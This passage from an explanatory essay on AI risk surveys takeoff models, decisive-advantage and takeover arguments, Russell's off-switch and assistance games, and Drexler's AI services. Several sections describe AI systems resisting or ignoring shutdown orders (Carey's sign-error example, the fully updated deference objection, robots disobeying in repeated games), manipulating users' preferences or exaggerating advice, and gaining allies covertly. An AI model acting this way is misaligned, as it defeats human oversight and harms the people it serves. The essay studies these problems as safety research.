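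- It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations were perfect.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could choose a better prior, but without data it would have no intelligent way to choose.
- It could gather better data, but for that it has to deal with the outside world.

Benthall concludes that rewriting its own software would not take a machine very far, and that concern should shift to policy on access to data. He grants that the argument is not decisive, because it leaves open how hard better data and faster hardware would be to get. AI companies already buy both on a huge scale. A ceiling is also reassuring only if it is low, and perfect calculation might be far beyond human ability. Straight-line growth could still give a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition if it ran at half a unit a minute rather than half a unit a year. Bostrom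 also does discuss rising recalcitrance, contrary to Benthall's claim, and says that a takeoff could be fast even if recalcitrance rose moderately, as long as effort grew quickly enough.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) bases his objection on the record of research in other fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same spending led to less than one. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. Thorstad thinks artificial researchers would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. He also expects bottlenecks. If a machine could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the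 remaining tenth, the whole process would become at most ten times faster.

Thorstad also doubts that more computing power brings a proportional gain in intelligence. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers' intelligence rose as much. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains. He warns against extrapolating growth curves as well. A famous 1960 model fitted an accelerating growth curve to world population and predicted that the population would be infinite by 2026.

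These points weaken Bostrom's 18-month illustration, which assumed constant effort and cited Moore's law. But the eighteenfold rise in effort weakens it less than Thorstad suggests, because that figure is for effort per doubling, whereas recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is effort per unit gained. Early doublings added thousands of transistors and later ones added billions, so the effort per transistor still fell steeply. Thorstad's objection therefore depends mostly on his claim that intelligence lags far behind transistor counts, which is plausible but hard to test without an agreed unit of intelligence.

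Diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers. When the systems' efficiency, A, doubles, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. This multiplies the rate of discovery by 2<sup>λ</sup>, where λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency divides the proportional rate of progress by 2<sup>β</sup>. Efficiency therefore grows at a rate proportional to A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.

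With illustrative values of λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.3 and growth explodes. If β is 0.9 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Thorstad's examples give good reason to think β is above zero. To rule out an explosion in this model, he would need to show β is at least as large as λ.

### Could one project outgrow the world?

In a guest contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies rarely give a small group a decisive advantage. The group usually sells or leases what it has, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. If it keeps the technology to itself, it still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage makes up for its small size. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete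 the rest of the world. He considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

A billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is $10 trillion, or roughly an eighth of world output in 2014. Christiano added in the comments that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's armed forces. The gain required depends heavily on the starting budget, so a developer that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach $10 trillion.

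One commenter replied that a project would not have to match the whole economy if it could overpower the main armies or steal what others produced. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that states were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to lose their own to it. He did allow for one route to sudden dominance, in which AI research abruptly became the most valuable activity in the world and a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent.

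Another commenter cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Others objected that the Spanish had large numbers of local allies and that European diseases did much of the damage. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that an AI could also gain allies, for example by secretly advising one side in a human war.

Kokotajlo (2019) later addressed the same dispute in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He concedes that no single nation pulled far ahead during the Industrial Revolution, because several leading powers always kept one another in check. One objection is that a single project would have to produce more innovation than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replies that a superintelligence could do so after an intelligence explosion. That reply works only if the explosion happens,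 so someone who rejects Bostrom's forecast of rapid growth has no reason to accept it.

### The time each round takes

Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Many models of recursive self-improvement assume that ability grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself. In those models, any power above one produces a vertical asymptote, a date by which ability would pass every finite level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organization Forethought, shows that this result depends on the choice of formula. If ability, A, grows at the rate A log A, it eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is still finite on any date.

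Adding up the time needed for each small increase in ability distinguishes the two cases. If ability A grows at a rate f(A), the total time to climb from a starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. The total is exactly two years for 0.5A² starting at 1, as in the table above, and infinite for A log A.

A smooth curve is also a simplification, because improvement comes in rounds. A model helps design its successor, which developers must train before it can help design the next one. The Forethought paper calls the length of a round the "generation time". For example, a system that starts at 1 and adds the square of its ability in each round goes to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. If rounds take six months, it reaches 1,806 after two years, whereas a smooth curve with the same rule would reach infinity after six months.

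If rounds have a minimum length, no amount of improvement per round can produce a vertical asymptote. To produce one, the rounds must shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, artificial researchers work to make computers faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the total never exceeds four years.

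If no round can take less than three months, the first four doublings take three years and nine months, and the fifth finishes at the end of year four. By then speed has increased 32-fold instead of infinitely. After that it doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold each year, which is still very fast.

A minimum of this kind seems likely. Designing a better way to train a large model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips can take decades. An agent can rewrite some of the software around a model in seconds, but that alone can improve the model only to a limited extent. The paper therefore considers it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a much faster exponential rate and eventually level off. A steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year, which could be dangerous even without an asymptote.

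### What present measurements can show

AI already does part of the work of improving AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives minor examples: AI systems have found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve existing ones. Leading AI companies increasingly talk about having AI do more of the work of building its successor. This partial help falls short of the crossover, where AI would do most of the work.

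We cannot tell from progress so far which curve AI is on. Suppose that some measure of ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. That growth is faster than exponential, but if the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, the measure would still be finite on every date. Whether there is a vertical asymptote depends on the whole curve, so measurements over a limited stretch cannot settle the question unless we assume a particular formula.

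How fast AI appears to improve also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The METR time horizon, a widely used index, tracks the length of the computer tasks that AI systems can complete, and in recent years it has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. A system with an infinite score would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new.

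The Forethought paper suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Those figures would show whether generation times were getting shorter and how close they were to a minimum.

No project is visibly pulling ahead of the others. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, are only months behind the leading models. This comparison leaves out stronger models that the leading laboratories have not released.

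### Why a lead of five weeks could matter

Close competition today is evidence against a dominant project only if growth keeps roughly its present shape. Suppose that a follower is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, behind the leader, and that both move along the same curve from the table. With constant recalcitrance, the leader is always about 5 percent ahead. With falling recalcitrance, the leader also starts 5 percent ahead, but the gap widens even though the follower makes no mistakes and stays exactly five weeks behind. When the leader reaches 20, the follower is at 10, and when the leader reaches 200, the follower is at about 18.

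The gap can widen even without a vertical asymptote. If both projects moved to an exponential curve with ten times the growth rate, the same five-week lead would put the leader about 65 percent ahead instead of 5 percent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists this advantage for whoever is a few months in front among the dangers of recursive self-improvement.

A wide gap might not last, however. If progress levelled off, the follower would reach the same level five weeks after the leader. To become a singleton, the leader would have to disable its rivals or get beyond their reach in that time, and governments that saw this coming could use the same five weeks to seize the project or destroy its computers.

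## The off-switch game: Russell's account of control

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell explains why developers might well give a powerful machine a harmful goal. He argues that AI researchers follow a "standard model", in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This is safe only if the objective covers everything people care about, and Russell thinks it almost never will. He wants developers to build machines that are unsure what people want, because such machines would have a reason to let people correct them or switch them off.

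### Fixed objectives

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the standard model to the old idea that a rational person acts in whatever way they expect to achieve their objectives. Engineers use the same idea when they minimize a cost function, as do economists when they maximize welfare and programmers when they define a reward that a machine learns to maximize by trial and error. The method works well for Go, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Outside such settings, people usually leave something out of the objective. In an example from *Human Compatible*, a machine makes the oceans less acidic by a process that asphyxiates everyone.

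A weak machine with a bad objective can do little damage. A more capable one finds more extreme ways to achieve the objective and is harder to stop. Russell compares this to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third wish is always to undo the first two. He thinks a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot fully specify what they want. The machine does not have to become conscious or invent its own goals.

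Russell agrees with Bostrom that a machine with almost any fixed objective would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But his explanation of the danger doesn't depend on a fast takeoff or a singleton. He also rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which machines will one day pass people. A search engine, for example, has an excellent memory but can't plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program.

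In Russell's account, the fault lies in how objectives are designed, so it can do harm long before superintelligence exists. A hospital algorithm had this fault because it predicted the cost of patients' care when its users needed to know how ill the patients were. The same fault becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable.

Russell looks for a different design because he does not expect people to avoid the danger by giving up on more capable machines. He estimates that using general-purpose AI to give everyone on Earth a respectable living standard would be worth $13.5 quadrillion, and the momentum toward building it seems to him unstoppable.

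### Recommender systems

Russell's best-known example from current technology is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Companies typically design it to maximize clicks. Russell argues that it can get more clicks by making users more predictable, whereas the companies might expect it to learn what each user likes. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In slides for a 2020 talk, Russell summed up the lesson as "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!"

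An example with invented numbers shows when changing a user's tastes would produce more clicks. Suppose that a user clicks on 10 percent of the items that match her present tastes, so 100 such items get 10 clicks. The system could instead show her 30 items that she clicks on only 5 percent of the time, but which gradually change her tastes so that she clicks on 20 percent of the next 70, for a total of 15.5 clicks. A system that plans over all 100 items would therefore change her tastes, while one that maximizes only the chance of the next click would not, because 10 percent is higher than 5.

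Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, make this condition explicit in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They argue that systems trained to optimize over a long horizon have a direct incentive to change users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. They want designers to estimate these shifts before deploying a system.

An incentive is not evidence that real platforms have changed anyone's politics. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Russell's claim bold and surprising and asks what supports it. To answer, researchers would need to know how far ahead a platform's software optimizes and separate its influence from everything else that affects people's views. Russell later wrote only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization.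 The example therefore illustrates well how a wrong objective could do harm, but it is weak evidence of how much harm has been done.

### Three principles

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes three principles to replace the standard model:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is its ultimate source of information about them.

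The principles are guidance for developers, not rules for a machine to read. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. "Behaviour" covers every kind of choice, including pressing an off switch. Russell also wants the machine to give at least a tiny probability to every logically possible preference, because no evidence could teach it a preference it had already ruled out.

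Uncertainty about the objective makes no difference to a machine that can never learn more about it. Such a machine can average over the possible objectives and treat the result as fixed. But if it can learn from people, it has a reason to wait for them to show it what they want.

### Why a machine might let someone switch it off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out this reasoning mathematically, with Russell as a co-author. In their model, a robot is considering one action, which has a value of u to a person. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but does not know u. The person does know u, although she may be unable to write down her preferences in general. The robot has three options:

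- It can act at once, which has an expected value of E[u], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.
- It can defer, which means telling the person its plan and waiting. She lets it go ahead if u is positive and switches it off if u is negative, so the expected value is E[max(u, 0)].

Deferring is never worse than the alternatives. Whatever u turns out to be, max(u, 0) is at least as large as both u and 0, so its average, E[max(u, 0)], is at least as large as both E[u] and 0. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out to be either good or bad.

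Suppose u is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot defers, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot benefits from waiting because the person's choice depends on u. If lightning were just as likely to switch the robot off when the action was good as when it was bad, the expected result of waiting would be a weighted average of the results of acting and switching off, which cannot beat the better of the two. A robot in the standard model treats a human decision to switch it off much like lightning, as an event that stops it from achieving an objective it already takes to be correct.

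### When people make mistakes

The proof assumes the person always chooses correctly. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, and that the robot is now 90 percent sure the action is good. Acting gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring gives 9 × (1 − e) − 2 × e, or 9 − 11e. Deferring is better only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 percent.

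The more certain the robot is, the less human error it will tolerate:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of switching off | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

At 100 percent, deferring can only match acting, and even that requires a person who never makes a mistake.

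A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. In their model, the person allows an action of value u with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−u/β</sup>), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, she wrongly stops the good action about 12 percent of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only about 2 percent of the time. If the action has a 90 percent chance of being good, deferring is worth about 7.9, still more than acting.

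They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is how strongly, on average, the person's approval responds to the action's true value, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worth more when the robot is uncertain and the person's choices reflect her interests, and less when the robot's best guess is far from zero and she is likely to overrule it.

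Sometimes people would want a robot to ignore them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not give the child an off switch. But a superintelligence might trust adults' judgement as little as adults trust a toddler's. If it were right about what people want, its refusal to defer would do them no harm, but it would be just as hard to stop if it were confident and wrong.

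Developers cannot solve this by making a machine as uncertain as possible. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too sure may not let people switch it off, and one that is too unsure is too inefficient to be useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

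### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a simple example of an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines these games formally, under the name in its title. A human and a robot act in a shared world, and a rule gives the probability of each new state of the world after they act. Their shared reward depends on a parameter, θ, that the robot cannot see. In a coding task, for example, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program has to pass. The players try to maximize the expected value of

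R<sub>1</sub> + γR<sub>2</sub> + γ²R<sub>3</sub> + …

where R<sub>1</sub> is the first reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises those probabilities as it watches the human.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person who acts as if it were not there, and infers what she wants. In an assistance game, the person can take the robot into account, perhaps by acting in a way that makes her goal clearer. The robot can ask a question or wait for more information. It also has a reason to avoid changing things when it doesn't know how much people value them.

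### When the machine knows something the person does not

The off-switch proof assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. That is unrealistic for a powerful AI, which might have more sensors and read far faster than she can. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, studies what happens when each side has information that the other lacks.

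In their main example, an AI has some code that would delete a person's unwanted files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI does not. The AI knows whether the code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, but the person does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

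| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits for permission. A person with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. A person with version 2.0 faces an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over both versions is 1.

They can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only on modern code. Running legacy code gives an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. When the AI waits, the person refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The policy is therefore worth (1 + 2.5)/2 = 7/4 on average. So even though the two share exactly the same interests and neither makes a mistake, the best available policy has the AI bypass the person and sometimes run code that she would have stopped if she had known everything.

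If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly. The average would rise to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2, and the AI could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI can always defer to a rational person who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information or allowing limited communication sometimes makes the best policy defer less often. Extra information never lowers the value of the best policy, so the AI and the person can do better together even as the AI defers less.

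### AssistanceZero: a builder in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, often with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a much larger one based on the building game Minecraft. A person wants to build a particular house, and an AI assistant that has not seen the plan tries to help. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with ten types of block (counting air), and there are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The pair gains a point for each correct change to the building and loses one for each wrong change.

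A standard learning method, PPO, failed at this task. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, and much of its reward depended on what its partner did, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warned that an assistant with that objective might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a system that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. One part of AssistanceZero's neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts the person's next action. The program then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of actions and choose one that looks good.

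To train the assistant, the researchers also needed a simulated person. They recorded 18 building sessions with five people and tested eight models of human behaviour. Models that only tried to maximize the reward built much faster than people did, while those that only imitated people accumulated small errors and built too slowly. The researchers chose a combination of imitation and planning, which built at about the human rate.

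Working alone, this simulated person needed about 245 building actions to finish roughly 90 percent of a house. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced the number to 241, while AssistanceZero reduced it to 179 and built about a quarter of the house itself.

Real participants built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and a participant broke one of the extra blocks, it broke others.

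The experiment shows that an assistance game can produce a useful helper even when the number of possible goals is enormous. It provides much less evidence about control, because the assistant had no off switch to disable and could do nothing worse than put a block in the wrong place.

### Learning together and signalling a goal

AssistanceZero has no guarantee about how well it will learn. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, give the first efficient learning methods with such a guarantee. In their model, the person sees her own preference in each round and acts, and the assistant sees only her action before it responds. Even with only ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of strategies, far too many to try them all.

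Their methods guarantee a total reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T<sup>3/4</sup>, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

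The guarantee depends on the person's learning method as well as the assistant's, and real people may not learn in the way the proof requires. It also assumes that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed in advance. The paper proves that learning faces fundamental limits if preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they would if a recommender system were changing its users' tastes.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for games in which a single human action is enough to reveal the goal. "Corrigible" here means open to human correction. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The target shape has either both remaining blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. The person wants both at the side, but the robot thinks there is only a 20 percent chance of that.

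She places a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it calculates that she was certain to make this move if she wanted two side blocks, and had a 50 percent chance of making it if she wanted the other shape. Its probability for the correct target rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. She could not have prevented this, because placing her own block on top would also have ruined her shape.

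A robot that expects her to choose informative moves does better. It reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have placed the top block, which fits only that shape. Since she placed the side block, the robot infers which shape she wants and places the last block correctly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible result whenever people can signal every goal with a different action and lose nothing by doing so. They tested the method only on this small block-building problem and left the case where one action suits several goals for later work.

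### How developers train leading models

The main methods for training AI assistants still use objectives that stay fixed while a model learns to meet them. A developer first trains a model to predict large amounts of text and then to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, identifies RLHF and Constitutional AI as the methods in large-scale use, and thinks the industry has largely moved past assistance games.

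RLHF follows Russell's third principle, because it trains the model on human choices. But it largely omits the second, since the model does not have to stay uncertain about what a particular user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that rewarding single answers discourages clarifying questions. They also point out that people can approve of answers that only look helpful, so the method can reward deception.

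They sketch an alternative for language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over several turns, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For coding, the reward could depend on tests the user cannot see, so the assistant would gain by fixing bugs the user had missed. This would give the assistant a reason to ask questions. But its reward would still depend on the judge or the tests, and any mistake in them would again give the assistant a wrong objective.

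### A wrong model of human preferences

A machine that is uncertain about people can still be certain of something false. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a safe option is worth 1 and a risky option is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the AI calculate a value of +54 where the true value is −50.

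An AI with the error assigns the risky option a value of either 2 or 54. It chooses that option over the safe one whatever the person tells it, and it ignores an order to shut down because it assigns shutting down a value of 0. The error and the bad outcome occur together 5 percent of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Even if the other 95 percent of cases all gave the maximum of 2, they would add only 1.9, so people would be better off without the AI.

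Testing might not reveal the error, because the faulty AI and a correct one both choose the risky option when it really is worth 2. Bostrom worries that a hostile machine would pretend to be friendly until it was strong enough to stop, but Carey's machine could pass a test without any plan to deceive.

Carey then adds a shutdown command that the AI has to obey. The person asks for the safe option and orders a shutdown if the AI chooses the risky one, which gives an expected value of 0.9. This works only if the AI cannot avoid the situation where the person can give the order. Offering the AI a large reward for shutting down does not help, because a correctly programmed AI would then shut itself down too. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small part that engineers can check, rather than on a perfect model of human preferences.

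The "fully updated deference" objection raises a similar problem: an AI might learn all it can from people and then stop deferring to them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and unsure only which colour that is. Russell's requirement that the AI give every possible preference some probability above zero is meant to prevent this. Carey replies that exact reasoning over every possible set of values is intractable, so developers would have to rely on shortcuts that could contain mistakes.

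The AI researcher Adam Gleave accepts this is a real problem, but notes that any method can fail if developers implement it wrongly. He also says that, as far as he knows, the researchers who proposed the off-switch game never believed it would work under Carey's assumptions. This defends their theorem but does not fully answer Carey, because people most need an off switch when the rest of the system has gone wrong.

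### The cost of asking

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, question the assumption that asking has no downside. They imagine a household robot that is very safe but practically useless because it asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. In the example with a 90 percent chance of a good action, a reliable answer raises the expected value from 7 to 9, so the robot should act without asking if the question itself reduces the value by more than 2. At 99 percent, that threshold falls to 0.2.

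A robot may also have reason to disobey a shutdown order when a task is repeated. If a person rejects its first proposal in a game of 100 rounds, the robot may do more good by staying on and proposing something else. Freedman and Gleave suggest letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut off", so that she can reject a plan without ending the game. Long plans are also harder for her to judge. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but it would then have to ask far more questions.

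These failures may be fairly mild. The robots in their examples usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest that researchers treat openness to correction as a matter of degree and study how much is enough. But mild failure is not guaranteed, since Carey's faulty machine goes straight ahead with the disastrous option.

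### Whose preferences?

The off-switch game includes only one person, but a powerful AI would affect many. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person holding the switch and −20 to her neighbour. She allows the action, and a robot that takes her approval as evidence of what is good for everyone is misled. Giving the neighbour a switch too would protect him, but if everyone could veto every action, the robot might never do anything.

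Researchers have extended assistance games to several people, but the mathematics does not determine how much weight each person should get. Russell lists this as an open problem. He also asks what a machine should do about people who want others to suffer or who care mainly about having more than their neighbours, and how it could compare the strength of different people's preferences. The same issue arises in RLHF. Spizzirri objects that it typically combines conflicting judgements by averaging or majority vote, which suppresses minority views.

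Spizzirri also doubts that even one person has the kind of preferences that assistance games assume. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no single function can rank every outcome correctly. In an assistance game, the AI is uncertain which function describes a person's preferences, but the game assumes that one exists. Spizzirri still calls Russell's approach an improvement on methods with a fixed target, because it allows humans to correct the AI.

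The off-switch result requires only that the person know whether she wants this action to go ahead, not that she have a complete ranking. People can often decide that without knowing how to weigh liberty against equality. The objection is stronger against an AI that makes large plans on its own, since it would have to settle many conflicts between values without asking.

Preferences also change, and an AI that tries to satisfy a person's preferences could find it easier to alter them, just as a recommender system could get more clicks by making its users more predictable. Russell's first principle does not specify whether the AI should serve the preferences the person has now, the ones she will have later, or the ones she would have had if the AI had left her alone. He regards this as another open problem.

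## Drexler's AI services and "AI as normal technology": forecasts without a dominant agent

Bostrom's first premise is that people will build a superintelligence and that it will be an agent. Two detailed forecasts contradict this. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expects AI to become superhuman at every kind of task without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people and organizations to stay in control and think even very capable AI will take decades to transform society.

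### Intelligence as a set of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from what people want AI to do, such as translate a document, drive a car or prove a theorem. He calls a system a service when it does a task for a client, which can be a person or another program. He expects services to multiply and improve until they cover anything people might ask for, including the development of new services. He calls this "comprehensive AI services". In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term that makes people think of an agent.

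Some of these services would be agents, but Drexler considers an agent that keeps rewriting itself and has open-ended goals in the world unnecessary. He argues that an intelligence explosion could happen without one, although many people assume it could not. In his view, AI research consists of separate tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing tests and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. If AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over these too, and each one it takes over speeds up the others. Progress could then become extremely fast even though no program was improving itself.

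Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence. A brilliant scientist who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. Similarly, developers can train a system and then release a version that no longer learns, which makes it easier to test. They can then train the next version on data from millions of uses.

Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to limit the instrumental convergence thesis. A superintelligent system could, for example, have the goal of translating one page well with as little computing time as possible. Acquiring resources or resisting shutdown would make it worse at that task, and Drexler writes that well-optimized components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Bostrom's agent, whose goal was exactly 32 paperclips, never stopped checking them because its goal didn't penalize checking, whereas developers would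 penalize a translation service for every extra second during training.

### Splitting up a design task

Drexler's main example is engineering design. Suppose that a town wants a footbridge. His scheme would divide the work roughly like this:

1. One service talks to the town's staff, looks at their sketches and writes a rough description of what they want.
2. Another turns the description into a technical specification, including the span, the load and the budget, and goes back to the staff when something is unclear.
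3. A third proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification and against general requirements that nobody thought to mention. It repeats this many times and stores useful designs in a shared library.
4. Other systems screen the best designs and compare them with competing proposals, and people choose one to build.
5. Developers use data on how the finished bridge performs to improve the services.

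Together, the AI services could design better bridges than any human engineer, but none of them has the job of getting a bridge built, gaining influence over the town or improving itself. Drexler thinks human oversight would not hold the work back, because finding out what the town wants is part of designing the bridge.

A service that recommends a design might still manipulate the town into accepting it. Drexler's answer is for developers to score the service on how good the result would be if the town took its advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design is worth 10 if the town builds it, and that an honest description has a 50 percent chance of persuading the town while an exaggerated one has a 90 percent chance. If developers score actual results, the honest description averages 5 and the exaggerated one averages 9. If they assume the town takes the advice, both score 10, so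 the service gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler admits that competition could undo this, since companies may do better selling appealing advice than good advice.

He makes a similar argument about power. Armies and financial traders will let machines make split-second decisions, because those who wait for a human will lose. Leaders have more time for strategic decisions. A machine that can make excellent strategic decisions can also offer leaders several excellent options, so they have little reason to give up the final choice.

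### Would people build agents anyway?

Drexler anticipated the objection that agents are more useful because the town would rather ask one system to get the bridge built than manage a collection of services. He argued that an agent would have to do the same subtasks internally, where they would be harder to inspect, and that another service could coordinate the rest and give the town a single point of contact.

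Drexler also concedes that people will want systems that plan and act in the world, and that there is no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents. He says connected services might start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build. Someone might also deliberately build an agent to make as much money as possible, which he considers an especially difficult problem. He thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it. His optimism depends on highly capable services coming first, so that people can use them to understand dangerous agents and to defend against them with far greater resources.

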